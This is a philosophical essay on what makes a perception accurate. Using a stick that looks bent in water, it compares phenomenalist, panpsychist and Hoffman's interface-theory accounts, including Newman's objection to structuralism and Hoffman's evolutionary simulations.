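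Mill defined matter as a "Permanent Possibility of Sensation". A table in an empty room is a standing possibility of certain sights and feelings, some of which become actual when a person walks in. Mill meant "certified" or "guaranteed" possibilities, which people can rely on in the right circumstances, not just logical ones, such as opening the kitchen door and seeing a tiger. These guaranteed possibilities change whether or not anyone is watching. In a passage quoted in *Defending Phenomenalism* (Pelczar, 2019), Mill points out that a fire goes out whether we are asleep or awake, which ends one possibility of warmth and light. He thought that such possibilities were all anybody could mean by a world that exists unperceived, and he offered a psychological explanation of why people believe in something more.

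### The conditionals for a straight stick

Some twentieth-century philosophers, including A. J. Ayer, turned Mill's idea into a claim about meaning. *Factual Phenomenalism* (Bolender, 1998) describes it as the claim that any statement about a physical thing means the same as some statement about actual or possible experiences. Those about possible experiences have the form "if one had such experiences, one would have such others". The if-clause must also be about experiences, because a clause like "if Ann went to the river" would mention a physical thing.

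For "there is a straight stick half in the water", the set would include these:

- If one seemed to look at the stick from the bank, one would have an experience as of something bent.
- If one seemed to walk along the bank while looking at it, the apparent bend would change.
- If one seemed to run a hand along it, one would feel something straight.
- If one seemed to lift it out and look again, one would have an experience as of something straight.
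- If one seemed to push it into a straight pipe, one would seem to see it slide through.

Words such as "stick" and "bank" stand in for descriptions of experiences. A proper version would describe what the experiences are like without mentioning physical things, and it would be endless because there are countless places to look from.

The bent look is on the list, so it can't be inaccurate just because it is irregular or surprising. But the shape it presents fits the list badly. If the stick had a kink at the waterline, it might look much the same from the bank, but one would feel the kink, see it when the stick was out of the water, and find that the stick jammed in the pipe. Ann's experience presents a shape that belongs with these conditionals, most of which are false of the actual stick.

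On Berkeley's view, it is hard to say what Ann gets wrong if she knows about refraction and expects the stick to feel straight. A phenomenalist can say that her experience is inaccurate whatever she expects, because its accuracy depends on what she and others *would* experience. But this works only if her experience conveys that the stick is bent, since a raw visual sensation without such content would not conflict with anything.

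Hallucinations and dreams fit even less well. In Pelczar's view, something is a real gold brick if the gold-brick experiences it makes possible "cohere with the totality of all potential experiences". The potential to dream of a gold brick is not enough. He explains coherence by example, saying that an experience coheres if it relates to that totality as a person's present experiences relate to their other experiences, and not as their dreams and hallucinations do. He calls this a working definition, and it depends on our already being able to tell waking experiences from dreams. According to Riley, Mill admitted that phenomenalism cannot explain this ability. That is a gap in Mill's psychology, but a theory can specify what accuracy is without explaining how people detect it.

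A phenomenalist still has to explain why the feel of the stick should outweigh its look from the bank, and counting experiences won't settle it. Smithson (2025), in *The Phenomenal Construction of Ordinary Objects*, gives an indirect answer. He imagines a judge who never makes mistakes in reasoning and knows every truth about what anyone experiences or would experience. The stick is straight if the judge, using our standards, would judge that it is. The judge doesn't make the stick straight, but imagining one lets us pick out the right pattern of experiences without describing it. Some philosophers similarly say that the laws of nature are whatever regularities an ideal physicist would recognise as laws.

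The judge would presumably choose "straight". A straight stick and water's regular effect on how things look together explain every item on the list, and water has the same effect on how oars and spoons look. A bent stick would have to straighten whenever anyone touched it or took it out of the water.

Smithson also explains how Ann and Ben can perceive the same stick. He compares each person's possible experiences to a detailed computer map that the judge can explore. Ann's map and Ben's should largely match, so the judge can identify the stick on one with the stick on the other. But if the Big Bang had produced two identical universes, the maps of people in different universes would match too. Smithson replies that some conditionals connect different people's experiences. If Ben seemed to lift the stick out of the water, Ann would see it move, but her double in the other universe would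 not. Berkeley and Vasubandhu had difficulty explaining what makes two people's experiences belong to one object, and Smithson's answer is clearer than theirs.

### Chisholm's objection

In 1948 Roderick Chisholm argued that a statement about a physical thing does not entail any conditional about what someone would experience. He was responding to C. I. Lewis, who had suggested that "there is a doorknob in front of me" entails that if I seemed to see a doorknob and to reach for it in a certain way, I would in all probability feel it. An entailment holds whatever else is true. But if I am paralysed and only hallucinate moving my arm, there could still be a doorknob in front of me, and I could seem to see it and reach for it, with little chance of feeling anything. Bolender's account of the argument gives a similar example, in which a red book will probably not look red under a strong blue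 light.

The conditionals about the stick have the same problem. For example, Ben's fingers might be too numb with cold to feel its shape. The phenomenalist could start instead from "the stick is straight and Ben's fingers are not numb", but would then have to translate the part about Ben's fingers into statements about experience too. That translation will have its own exceptions, and dealing with them will bring in still more physical conditions.

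Many philosophers thought this refuted phenomenalism. Bolender accepts that it refutes the claim about meaning, but argues that physical facts could still depend on facts about experience. He points out that materialism survived a similar problem. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that very different physical systems might all feel pain, so no particular physical condition is necessary for it. Many materialists responded by claiming only that the mental facts as a whole could not differ unless the physical facts did. A phenomenalist can likewise claim that two possible worlds with the same actual and possible experiences would have the same physical facts. Ben's numb fingers then pose no special difficulty, because the numbness also changes other possible experiences, such as what he would feel if he touched anything else.

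Pelczar also treats a physical thing as part of a larger whole. He compares this to the materialist view that the firing of certain nerve fibres amounts to pain in a working brain but not in a Petri dish. He adds that Chisholm's argument doesn't apply to his theory, because he doesn't define potentials for experience using conditionals like Lewis's.

If only the whole pattern of possible experience settles the physical facts, no limited stretch of experience can guarantee that a perception is accurate. Ayer thought that enough ordinary experience could establish that there had been a telephone on his desk, even if it later seemed to turn into a flowerpot. Bolender imagines hearing a voice from nowhere that correctly predicts a series of bizarre experiences, such as baby chicks with tiny umbrellas coming out of a crack in the earth. The voice then announces that no physical object has ever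 existed. Anyone who heard it would have some reason to doubt that the telephone had ever existed.

Phenomenalists can therefore allow for mistakes that nobody ever recognises, but not for a mistake that no *possible* experience would reveal. Smithson accepts this consequence. He argues that if people learned that a demon was causing all their experiences, they would eventually go back to talking about tables and chairs as before, and what they said would be true. Someone who thinks the demon's victims would be wrong about everything has to reject phenomenalism.

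### Why the possible experiences agree

Chalmers objects that phenomenalism leaves the order among possible experiences unexplained, and this objection is harder to answer. A phenomenalist can't say that the stick itself makes all the looks and feels agree, because the stick consists only of the possible experiences that need explaining.

Chalmers distinguishes two forms of phenomenalism. On the weak form, physical facts depend on facts about possible experiences, but facts of another kind may explain why those experiences would occur. On the strong form, all facts depend on facts about possible experiences, so nothing else can explain them. His objection is to the strong form.

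Michael Pelczar replies that chances of experience can be basic. According to the abstract of *Phenomenalism* (Pelczar 2022), for there to be a rock is just for there to be a tendency towards the kind of experiences that somebody has in perceiving one. In the earlier paper, he contrasts a wine glass, which tends to shatter because of how its atoms are arranged, with a radon atom, which has about a 50% chance of decaying within four days even though, as far as anyone knows, nothing about the atom explains this. Pelczar thinks potentials for experience are like the radon atom's potential to decay.

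The Australian philosopher David Armstrong held that powers of this sort can't exist on their own, because something that isn't itself a power must be responsible for them. Pelczar replies by imagining another possible world where radon has a 90% chance of decaying within four days, but by an enormous fluke only half of it does. Everything that happens there is the same as here, yet the chances are different, so the chances can't depend on what happens.

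To show what a world of basic potentials would be like, Pelczar describes objects in darkness that occasionally light up for no further reason. The chance that one will light up in a certain way may depend on the chances for others. He then asks the reader to replace the flashes with experiences and remove everything except those experiences and the potentials for them. Most potentials never become actual. According to Smithson, Pelczar's 2022 book analyses the conditionals about experience as conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a feeling of straightness given the experience of running a hand along a stick.

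Pelczar can explain some potentials for experience by appealing to others. He can accept that silt deposits explain the Mississippi delta while holding that the silt, the river and the delta are all potentials for experience. He treats people's agreement in the same way. When two people play catch, the ball looks bigger to one as it looks smaller to the other. Pelczar accepts the usual explanation, which involves the ball, light, eyes and brains, and adds only that these things are potentials too. He could say the same about the refraction that makes a stick look bent in water.

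In an earlier book, Pelczar argued that a relatively small set of conditionals, corresponding to the laws of nature and the starting conditions, explains all the others. Chalmers answers that this set is still enormous, because the laws of physics seem to hold wherever anyone looks. He thinks a separate world in which the laws really are true would explain this much better. Pelczar concedes that complexity is a disadvantage of his view but thinks the alternatives have worse problems.

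The comparison with radon is only a partial answer to this. It shows that it can be reasonable to treat chances as basic, but the radon case involves only the simple fact that all atoms of the same kind have the same chance of decaying. The chances of experience must all fit the shape of one stick, as seen from every angle and felt by every hand. Explaining some of these chances by others, as with the delta, does not explain why they all follow laws that physicists can state much more simply in terms of light and matter. Riley would not try to explain this at all. On his reading of Mill, phenomenalists observe the regularities in experience and do not claim to know why they occur. This position is consistent, but it concedes Chalmers's point.

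Pelczar's view also treats potentials for experience, rather than experiences themselves, as basic. He accepts that a world could have all the potentials ours has, and therefore all the same physical things, even if nobody in it ever experienced anything. Chalmers still considers this kind of view a form of idealism, because the basic potentials are all potentials for something mental.

The philosopher John Foster held that the physical world is the "logical creation" of natural constraints on human sense-experience. In *A World for Us* (2008), he attributed the organisation of this experience to God. On his view, a stick exists because things are disposed to appear to people as if it did, and God's role makes the result an objective world and not just a shared appearance. God's role also gives all the possible experiences of the stick a single source and makes Foster's view a form of weak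 phenomenalism, which avoids the explanatory objection. But Foster's explanation, like Berkeley's, is only as strong as the case for God.

Chalmers thinks weak phenomenalism is unstable. Once something else explains why the stick would look and feel as it does, there is pressure to say this other thing *is* the stick. If God's plan causes people's experiences of the stick, for instance, why not identify the stick with part of the plan? Chalmers sees more promise in a view on which physical facts depend on the normal causes of appearances. Fumerton (2025), in *Phenomenalism or the Causal Theory of Objects*, likewise considers whether a causal theory of objects might be more plausible than Pelczar's phenomenalism.

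### Constructed objects in a physical world

Smithson assumes that an independent physical reality causes people's experiences and explains why they cohere, but he argues that ordinary objects such as stones and books are not part of it. He calls them "phenomenal constructions", things whose existence consists in a certain coherence among actual and possible experiences.

Smithson introduces the idea with rainbows. Nobody who flies towards a rainbow finds a coloured arch in the sky, yet people point at rainbows and say that they failed to notice one. He suggests that rainbows really exist, although one could deny it. He also suggests that a rainbow's existence is, very roughly, the fact that people in certain conditions have, or would have, rainbow experiences that fit together.

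Smithson's main argument begins with a demon who causes all of someone's experiences. The victim can still attend to the book-like thing that seems to be present and think, "*That* looks darker than its background." Smithson infers that the thought is about something. What it is about depends on the rules for using the word "that". Someone who points at a kangaroo could be referring to the animal or just to its surface, depending on which later acts of pointing would count as picking out the same thing. The victim could similarly adopt a rule on which "that" refers to something that other people can also see and that is still there when everyone's eyes are closed. The demon plays no part in these rules. So if the same experiences had physical causes, as they presumably do, the same constructed objects would exist.

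Smithson then argues that people ordinarily talk about these constructed objects, for example when they say "this book". Physical things may be very unlike how they seem. Colour experience, for example, corresponds more closely to states of the brain than to the physical states of the things people see. But constructed objects have the qualities that people's experiences, taken together, present them as having. If he is right, everyday perception can be accurate even if physics describes something quite different. It can also be inaccurate, as when Ann's experience of the stick doesn't fit with the rest of what people would experience of it.

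The argument depends on the disputed view that competent speakers can establish that something exists just by applying the rules for a word. Smithson doesn't defend this view at length and lets readers treat his conclusion as conditional on it. A realist could also accept that constructed objects exist but deny that "stick" refers to one, since people think of a stick as a physical thing. Smithson calls this belief a theoretical opinion and gives more weight to people's everyday judgements about which objects are there and what they are like.

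### When two patterns conflict

If accuracy is fit with a whole pattern, experiences that fit two patterns equally well may be a problem. Some apparent conflicts are harmless. Pelczar discusses two scientific theories, one about "zeta particles" and the other about "omega waves", that no possible observation could distinguish. He thinks they would describe the same physical facts, just as two projections of the globe can convey the same information although one splits Australia in two. In Smithson's example, someone might treat a book seen at one time and a bird seen later as a single "book-bird". This grouping is odd, but it doesn't imply that anyone would see anything different.

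In a harder case, half the population finds the stick bent by every test, including touch and the pipe, and the other half finds it straight. If nothing one half does affects the other half's experiences, they are like the people in Smithson's twin universes, and each half can be right about its own stick. But if Ann sees her bent stick rise when Ben lifts his straight one, then by Smithson's test they are perceiving the same stick, and half the possible experiences of it are of a bent stick and half are of a straight one.

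Smithson's judge would have no other evidence. On Smithson's principle, "that is straight" and "that is bent" are each true only if the judge would affirm it. If the judge could not decide, neither sentence would be true, and neither half of the population would perceive the shape accurately. A phenomenalist could instead say that the stick is bent for Ann's half and straight for Ben's. Everyone would then be right, but the two halves would no longer disagree, much as if each experience were its own target.

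When experiences conflict, the more numerous ones need not determine what exists. Pelczar considers a world that contains only a computer, some brains in vats and a barren planet, in which the computer gives the brains experiences just like ours. He is willing to grant that there are no trees there, although nearly everything the inhabitants experience suggests that there are. The trees are ruled out because somebody could perceive the vats. The vats presumably take priority because the computer and the brains explain the experiences of trees, while trees would not explain the possible experiences of vats. Fit would then depend on which things explain which experiences. In the divided population, neither shape explains the other half's experiences. A realist can still say that one half is wrong, even if nobody could find out which, but a phenomenalist has nothing that could make this true.

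## Panpsychism: experience as the inner nature of matter

Phenomenalists have trouble explaining why all the possible experiences of a stick agree, because they think the stick is just those possibilities. A panpsychist can explain it the way most people would. There is a stick in the river, it reflects light and resists people's hands, and it would have its shape even if nobody had ever lived. The panpsychist adds that the smallest parts of the stick have very simple experiences of their own. If those parts consist entirely of experience, the stick is entirely mental, but it doesn't depend on Ann or Ben.

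### From Russell to panpsychism

The reasoning goes back to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell argued that physicists describe basic things only by their relations to other things. For example, they describe mass by how particles respond to forces, and forces by what they do to particles. Alter and Nagasawa, in *What is Russellian Monism?*, quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's conclusion that "science finds only dispositions all the way down." Blackburn considered the likeliest exceptions and found that hardness is a tendency to resist, and that we know the strength of an electric field only through its effects.

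None of this identifies what has the dispositions. Russell thought that percepts, the experiences people have when they perceive things, are the one part of the physical world they know "otherwise than abstractly". If experience is the only part of the world we know from the inside, the rest may be similar. Russell did not go this far, and favoured neutral monism, the view that the basic stuff is neither mental nor physical. Strawson reaches panpsychism by arguing that experience could not emerge from wholly non-experiential matter, and Goff defends it as a proposal about what physicists leave out. Chalmers says he has "flirted heavily" with it.

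Human experience is weak evidence about electrons, and there are other ways to fill the gap Russell identified. Some philosophers propose "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences but produce experience when they combine in the right way. Sydney Shoemaker argued that all properties are dispositional, in which case there may be no gap to fill. So Russell's point allows for experience in matter but gives little reason to believe it is there. The panpsychist's better argument is that human experience has to come from somewhere.

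The pure version of panpsychism is a kind of idealism in which experience must underlie even position and causal power. Chalmers sees advantages in its having only one kind of basic property, in our having some idea what that kind is like, and in not needing to explain how mental things act on non-mental ones. On the mixed version, a stick's straightness could be a non-mental arrangement of things that have experiences, and a perception could match it in much the way a dualist would describe.

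### Matching relations and not feelings

Nobody who looks at a table feels what its particles feel, so if accurate perception required this, no perception of a table would be accurate. The panpsychist can instead require that the structure of the experience match the structure of the table. When Ann sees a table, her experience presents a flat top above four legs, with one leg near each corner. Her experience is accurate if the parts of the table stand in corresponding relations. If the particles all exchanged feelings but kept their relations, her experience would be just as accurate.

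In his own account of what we know about the physical world, Russell assumed that a difference between two percepts implies a difference between their causes. When someone hears notes of different pitch, the causes must differ in some way that forms a series, as the pitches do, though we can't tell what those causes are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compares this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from being told about it.

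Newman also gives an exact definition of "same structure". A set *A* with a relation *R* has the same structure as a set *B* with a relation *S* if we can pair their members one-to-one so that two members of *A* stand in *R* exactly when their partners in *B* stand in *S*. For example, suppose *A* is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and their knowing each other.

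### Newman's objection

Newman admired Russell's theory but found a serious flaw in it. Suppose Ann experiences three stripes, red, white and blue from left to right. The relation "to the left of" holds between red and white, white and blue, and red and blue. Any three things can be matched with the stripes, such as a spoon with red, the Moon with white and Ben's toothache with blue. In standard logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so there is a relation that holds only between the spoon and the Moon, the Moon and the toothache, and the spoon and the toothache. Under that relation, these three things have the same structure as Ann's experience.

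This works for any structure and any collection, "provided there are the right number of them," as Newman puts it. If we say only that *some* relation gives the world the same structure as Ann's experience, we have said no more than that the world contains three things.

Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, point out that the problem remains after we have settled which things we are talking about. Ruling out the spoon and the Moon because light from a flag caused Ann's experience therefore doesn't solve it. The three stripes of the flag can be put in six orders, and each order has its own list of pairs, so Ann's experience would match the flag just as well if she saw it in a mirror, with blue on the left. She could be wrong about the number of stripes, but not about their order.

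So accuracy becomes almost trivial after all, though not because the flag consists of experience. A physicalist who thought accuracy required only this kind of match would have the same problem.

Newman considered the reply that a mere list of pairs is a "fictitious" relation, and that the match must involve a real one. He answered that real relations are too easy to find. If we name some objects using letters from two alphabets, for example, "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real but trivial relation among them. It would be better to require an *important* relation, but if we know only which things relations in the outside world hold between, we can't tell which relations are important.

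Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman dated 24 April 1928, which Demopoulos and Friedman reprint. He wrote that his claims to know only the structure of the physical world were "either false or trivial". He added that he had never really meant this, because he had always assumed that percepts and unperceived events could overlap in space and time, and that people can perceive this kind of overlap. Landini argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that the published text of the letter is missing a crucial "not".

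### Which relation has to match

Kleiner, in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, traces the problem to requiring that the things in the structure exist in the world without also requiring that the relation correspond to anything there. The remedy is to specify which relation in the world the experience has to match, and philosophers have tried several ways of doing this.

Rudolf Carnap met the same problem in his own work in 1928 and restricted relations to "founded" ones, roughly those that are natural and that people can experience. He suggested treating foundedness as a basic notion of logic, which Demopoulos and Friedman find absurd. But a panpsychist doesn't need it to belong to logic. A panpsychist can explain what accuracy *is* as long as some relations are natural, even if no one can define "natural".

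But this is still too permissive. The stripes of the flag can also be ordered by brightness, by weight or by when they were sewn on, and all of these orders seem fairly natural. If the blue stripe were the heaviest and the red one the lightest, the mirror view, with blue on the left, would match the order of weight. We need the particular relation that an experience of left and right is about.

Causes can help identify the relation an experience must match to be accurate. Alter and Nagasawa suggest that "cause" and "law" might refer to causation and lawhood directly, without being defined by structure, and they propose understanding structure as causal and spatiotemporal. A panpsychist could then say that an experience of left-to-right order must match whichever relation normally causes such experiences. That relation is position, not weight, so the mirror view is inaccurate.

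This answer works only if causation is more than another pattern that any collection could have. Hedda Hassel Mørch has proposed that experiences have causal powers by their nature. Pain, for example, would make whoever feels it try to avoid it. If she is right, a person in pain knows at least one case of causation directly, and the pure panpsychist can perhaps suppose that particles affect one another in a similar way. This partly meets Newman's demand, but someone could believe in such powers without being a panpsychist.

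Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of some relation. He suggested "causal proximity", which we would learn from neighbouring percepts and then extend to events that nobody perceives, but he doubted that the extended notion would be clear enough to apply to atoms. He also saw that once Russell allowed one piece of direct knowledge beyond structure, people could ask why there should not be more, which left the way open "for an attack from the idealist side."

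In a passage that Kleiner quotes, William Seager says that giving things an experiential inner nature is "exactly what is required to avoid Newman's problem". This seems too hopeful. If the particles in the flag have experiences, we have some idea what kind of thing stands in the relations, which we could not get from Russell's theory. But Newman's objection arises even when we know which things we are talking about. We still need to know how they are related, and an inner feeling in each stripe does not determine how the stripes are arranged.

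A panpsychist would have a stronger position if the relations among the particles were also of a kind that people know from experience. We know some relations among experiences directly, such as when two colours appear side by side in one visual field or a person hears a bell while feeling cold. But these relations hold within a single mind, whereas the particles in a flag are supposed to be separate subjects.

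### Space between subjects

Distance is a problem for micro-idealism, the view that the basic experiences belong to the smallest things. Physicists say particles are at various distances from one another. If everything basic is experiential, each distance must consist in an experiential relation between two subjects, and Chalmers finds it very hard to understand what such a relation could be. He considers empathy, joint attention and perceiving one another's mental states, but these all seem to consist in what each subject experiences separately, so they are not basic relations between subjects.

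A micro-idealist could instead say that each particle's position is a felt quality within it that works like a set of coordinates. The order of the stripes would then be like the order of musical notes, which we understand from our own experience. This would be a good answer to Newman, but Chalmers thinks it would be especially hard to reconcile with modern physics.

Physicists might also discover that space is not basic. Many current attempts to unify quantum mechanics and relativity derive ordinary spacetime from something deeper, but this deeper structure usually includes spaces of its own, whose relations would raise the same question. Some properties in quantum mechanics also seem to belong to whole systems rather than single particles, so there may be no smallest things to have the basic experiences. A single mind containing everything would avoid many of these problems, because spatial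 relations could hold within one subject's experience, as they do in a visual field.

The remaining option is to accept that space is not mental. Chalmers thinks a world of minds in non-mental space would not strictly be idealist, but would be close enough to be interesting. Accuracy about shape would also be straightforward to explain in such a world. The pure micro-idealist, who holds that the stick consists of experiences, cannot yet explain what makes it straight.

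### Perfect and imperfect accuracy

A match between relations seems to leave out the simple, vivid redness that an apple seems to have spread over its surface. In *Perception and the Fall from Eden*, Chalmers imagines a world, Eden, where apples had "perfect" redness, exactly the quality they seem to have, and people were directly acquainted with it. Then people ate from the Tree of Illusion and found that a thing's apparent colour could change while the thing itself stayed the same. When they ate from the Tree of Science, they found that light and nerves lie between an apple and anyone's experience of it, and that explaining colour vision doesn't require perfect redness.

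Chalmers's main argument against perfect colours in our world involves two communities. Everyone's eyes and brain work as they should, but the same apple normally causes red experiences in one community and green experiences in the other. If both communities perceive the apple's perfect colour accurately, the apple is both perfectly red and perfectly green. By the same reasoning it has every other perfect colour too, so no experience of colour could be wrong. If only one community is right, it is hard to see why it would be that one rather than the other, and we would have little reason to think we belonged to it. Chalmers concludes that neither is right and that nothing in our world has a perfect colour.

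This seems to make every colour experience an illusion, but Chalmers preserves the ordinary distinction between seeing a red wall as red and seeing a white wall as red because, unknown to the viewer, it is bathed in red light. He recognises two standards of accuracy. A red experience is *perfectly* accurate only if the object has perfect redness. It is *imperfectly* accurate if the object has a property that plays the role perfect redness played in Eden, which is mainly to cause red experiences under normal conditions. The red wall has such a property, probably a way of reflecting light, and the white wall does not. People usually mean imperfect accuracy by "accuracy", so Chalmers isn't saying that ordinary perceptions are wrong in the usual sense.

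The panpsychist can adopt both standards. How an apple reflects light depends on what its particles do, which on this view depends on their experiences. A red experience can therefore be imperfectly accurate whatever the particles' experiences feel like. Even if the particles felt reddish, that would not help people perceive the apple, because it would look the same to them if its particles felt different but behaved the same way.

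Chalmers's ordinary standard also specifies which relation an experience has to match, so it is one way to develop the causal answer to Newman. Chalmers admits that there is no sharp line between normal and abnormal conditions, and he doesn't expect anyone to define the match fully. He partly works backwards from our judgements about which experiences are accurate. He also allows that other subjects might hold their experiences to a different standard. For example, we don't usually call a smell accurate or inaccurate, but he imagines that dogs would if they could make such judgements.

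### Whether things can keep their colours

Some panpsychists object to giving up colours so easily. Ramm, in *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective*, complains that the usual kind of panpsychism puts the red we experience in the brain and leaves the rose without it. On that view, roses only seem red, and everyone who sees them as red is mistaken.

Ramm defends a different panpsychism, based on the work of Douglas Harding, a twentieth-century philosopher and mystic. In his view, things exist within fields of awareness, rather than awareness existing within things. A thing is all of its appearances to observers at every distance, so Ann is a human being from a few metres away and a collection of cells from very close up. Whatever appears to others is also an observer, or a group of observers. Ramm explains how the wind can break a vase in an empty room by interactions among the many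 subjects that make up the air, the curtain and the vase. These other finite minds keep the vase in existence, a role Berkeley gave to God.

Since the rose consists of its appearances, and some of these are red, the redness belongs to the rose. Ramm counts this as an advantage over other kinds of panpsychism but admits that it does not settle the matter. He also accepts the complication that "the rose is red" will mean that it appears red to particular observers in specific conditions, and that other creatures may not see it as red at all.

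This concedes a lot, because the white wall also appears red to particular observers in specific conditions, namely those under the red lamp. If that is enough to make something red, the wall is as red for them as the rose is. In Harding's system, illusions differ from ordinary perceptions only in degree, because they are less coherent and fewer subjects share them. But everyone in the room may agree about the wall, so Ramm would have to appeal to how it looks in other light, much as a phenomenalist would. Ramm makes a physical thing consist in how it appears, which is a form of anti-realist idealism and has that view's usual difficulty with error.

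The advantage is also smaller than it looks. Ramm himself stresses that colours seem to be non-relational, belonging to a thing in its own right. If the rose is red only for certain observers, its colour is still not quite as it seems. By Chalmers's ordinary standard, people who see roses as red are already right, so a panpsychist can avoid mass error without making roses depend on observers.

### Who does the perceiving

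Ann's experience can match the stick or fail to match it only if there is an Ann who has the experience. If the only basic experiences belong to particles, hers must somehow consist of theirs. Explaining how this could happen is the *combination problem*. William James illustrated it with twelve men who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard they concentrate and however closely they stand together, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence.

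The particles in Ann's brain are in a similar position. Presumably none of them experiences a stick. The stick can look bent only to someone who is aware of the parts above and below the water together. If the particles' experiences never combine into such an awareness, nobody perceives the stick, accurately or inaccurately.

Chalmers divides the problem into questions about how small subjects could make up a larger one, how their qualities could make up the qualities we experience, and how the structure of matter could give rise to the structure of experience. The last question matters especially for accuracy. When Ann looks at the river, she sees a modest number of shapes laid out in front of her, but her brain contains an enormous number of particles arranged quite differently. If her experience had the same structure as her brain, it would not present anything like a stick.

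Goff has argued that we can conceive of all the particles in a person having their experiences without there being any further subject. If so, the particles' experiences don't by themselves guarantee that there is an experiencing person. A panpsychist can reply that the particles *cause* a further mind to exist, which is then also basic. This provides a perceiver, but it brings back the dualist's difficulty in finding anything for that mind to cause.

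Ramm thinks the problem seems so hard because people imagine subjects as ghostly things shut inside objects. He says that from the inside, a subject is more like an opening in which things appear, and openings can merge, as two holes in a piece of cloth do when their edges meet. The comparison makes it easier to imagine two minds becoming one. But neither hole survives as a separate hole, whereas on the view that comes from Russell, the particles in Ann's brain need to keep their own experiences, because those experiences underlie the particles' mass and charge.

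The combination problem may be a good reason to reject micro-idealism. It doesn't show that accuracy would be trivial or meaningless if the problem had a solution, since a combined mind could still be wrong about things outside it.

### A straight stick made of experiences

If the panpsychist either solves these problems or accepts non-mental space and a basic mind for each person, the stick in the river consists of particles that have experiences, and it is straight because of how they are arranged. Chalmers thinks sight and touch present the same perfect spatial properties, whereas Berkeley thought they present nothing in common. So on Chalmers's view, Ann's experience of a bent stick conflicts with Ben's experience of a straight one.

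By the ordinary standard, Ben's experience is accurate because the stick has the shape that normally causes experiences of straightness when people see things through air or handle them. Ann's experience is inaccurate even if she knows about refraction and expects the stick to feel straight. Neither verdict depends on what the particles feel or on how many people are standing on the bank. Ann and Ben perceive the same stick, and it causes what they see and feel, so it is no coincidence that Ben can pick it up.

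Phenomenalists had trouble with a population in which half the people find the stick bent by every test and the other half find it straight. For the panpsychist, the answer depends on how the first half perceive other things. If most sticks of this shape look and feel straight to them, they are wrong about this one, even if they can never find out. But if every such stick looks and feels bent to them, they are like the community that sees red apples as green. The same shape then normally causes experiences of straightness in one half and bentness in the other, and by the ordinary standard both halves perceive the stick accurately. To say that only one half is right, the panpsychist would have to hold that the stick has a perfect shape, exactly as that half experiences it.

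## Hoffman's evolutionary argument that perception hides reality

Even if the stick in the river consists of particles that have experiences, Ben can feel its shape accurately as long as relations in his experience match relations among the stick's parts. Donald Hoffman argues that human senses almost certainly don't preserve such relations. Natural selection favors perceptions that help an animal survive and reproduce, and he thinks these hardly ever match the world, even in structure. His argument doesn't depend on what the world is made of, although he also proposes that it consists of "conscious agents". Some critics complain that an argument from biology refutes itself if it casts doubt on everything biologists perceive. Hoffman's argument also faces difficulties on its own terms.

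### Icons on a desktop

Hoffman calls his view the *interface theory of perception*. Hoffman and Prakash (2014), in *Objects of consciousness*, compare what people perceive to a computer desktop. The icon for a text file may be a blue rectangle in the lower left corner of the screen. The file itself is not blue or rectangular, and is probably not in the lower left corner of the computer. But the user can open the file by clicking the icon, or delete it by dragging the icon to the bin. The icon is useful partly because it hides the circuits and voltages that the user would otherwise have to deal with.

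On this theory, space and time are the desktop, and physical objects are icons on it. Physicists have long said that a solid stone is mostly empty space with atoms in it. Hoffman and Prakash go further and count the atoms as icons too, since they are also objects in space.

An obvious objection is that if a cobra is only an icon, Hoffman should be willing to pick it up by the tail. He and Prakash answer that they take icons seriously but not literally. Dragging a blue, rectangular icon to the bin by mistake can delete a person's work, even though the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular.

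### Four perceptual strategies

Let *W* be the set of possible states of the world and *X* the set of perceptions an organism can have. A perceptual strategy is a map *p* from *W* to *X*, which assigns to each state of the world the perception it produces. (In the general version, *p* assigns each state a probability of producing each perception.) Hoffman and Prakash distinguish four kinds:

- A *naive realist* strategy has *X* = *W*, and *p* preserves all the structure of *W*. The organism perceives the whole truth and nothing else.
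- With a *strong critical realist* strategy, *X* is a part of *W*, and *p* preserves the structure of that part. The organism perceives some of the truth.
- With a *weak critical realist* strategy, *X* need not be part of *W*, but *p* still preserves structure. The organism's perceptions match the world only in structure.
- With an *interface* strategy, *X* need not be part of *W*, and *p* need not preserve structure.

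"Naive realist" here is unrelated to the view that a tree is a constituent of the experience of seeing it. Each kind of strategy includes the ones before it, so an interface strategy may happen to preserve structure. An interface strategy that doesn't preserve structure is called "strict".

An ordinary thermometer illustrates weak critical realism. The column of liquid isn't hot, but it is higher when the air is hotter. A device that lit up green at 20 degrees and red at both 0 and 40 would be more like a strict interface. People could use it to tell whether they would be comfortable, but not which of two red days was hotter. The panpsychist's structural match requires only weak critical realism, so the important question is whether natural selection would produce even that.

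### The simulations

Hoffman and his collaborators tested the strategies in computer simulations. In one kind of game, two animals take turns choosing among territories that hold different quantities of a resource. Each animal sees a territory only as one of a few colours. More of the resource is not always better. With water, for example, an animal can die of thirst if there is too little and drown if there is too much.

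In another kind of simulation, perceptual systems evolve. Each system assigns red or green to each of 11 quantities, whose payoffs might be 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. An agent that sees the five lowest quantities as red and the rest as green preserves their order, but this hardly helps it choose, because the average payoff is 9.2 for red and 11 for green. An agent that sees the middle five as green and the rest as red gets an average payoff of 17.6 from green and only 4 from red. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring.

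Hoffman and Prakash report that in hundreds of thousands of games in randomly chosen worlds, strategies that perceived some or all of the truth nearly always died out when they competed with interfaces tuned to fitness. In the evolving populations, the truth-perceiving strategies were not fit enough to get established. *The Interface Theory of Perception*, a short article by Hoffman, states that among perceptions of equal complexity, accurate ones are never fitter than ones tuned to fitness and are "generically" less fit.

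In the technical sense of "generically", a point picked at random on a plane generically lies off the horizontal axis, because the axis has no area, even though it contains infinitely many points. Hoffman and Prakash accept that human perception might be an exception, but compare this to holding the winning lottery ticket. The odds can look long. For example, if 11 quantities had 11 different payoffs in random order, the chance that the payoffs would steadily rise or steadily fall would be about one in 20 million. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (2020), Prakash, Fields and colleagues obtain similar results for several kinds of mathematical structure.

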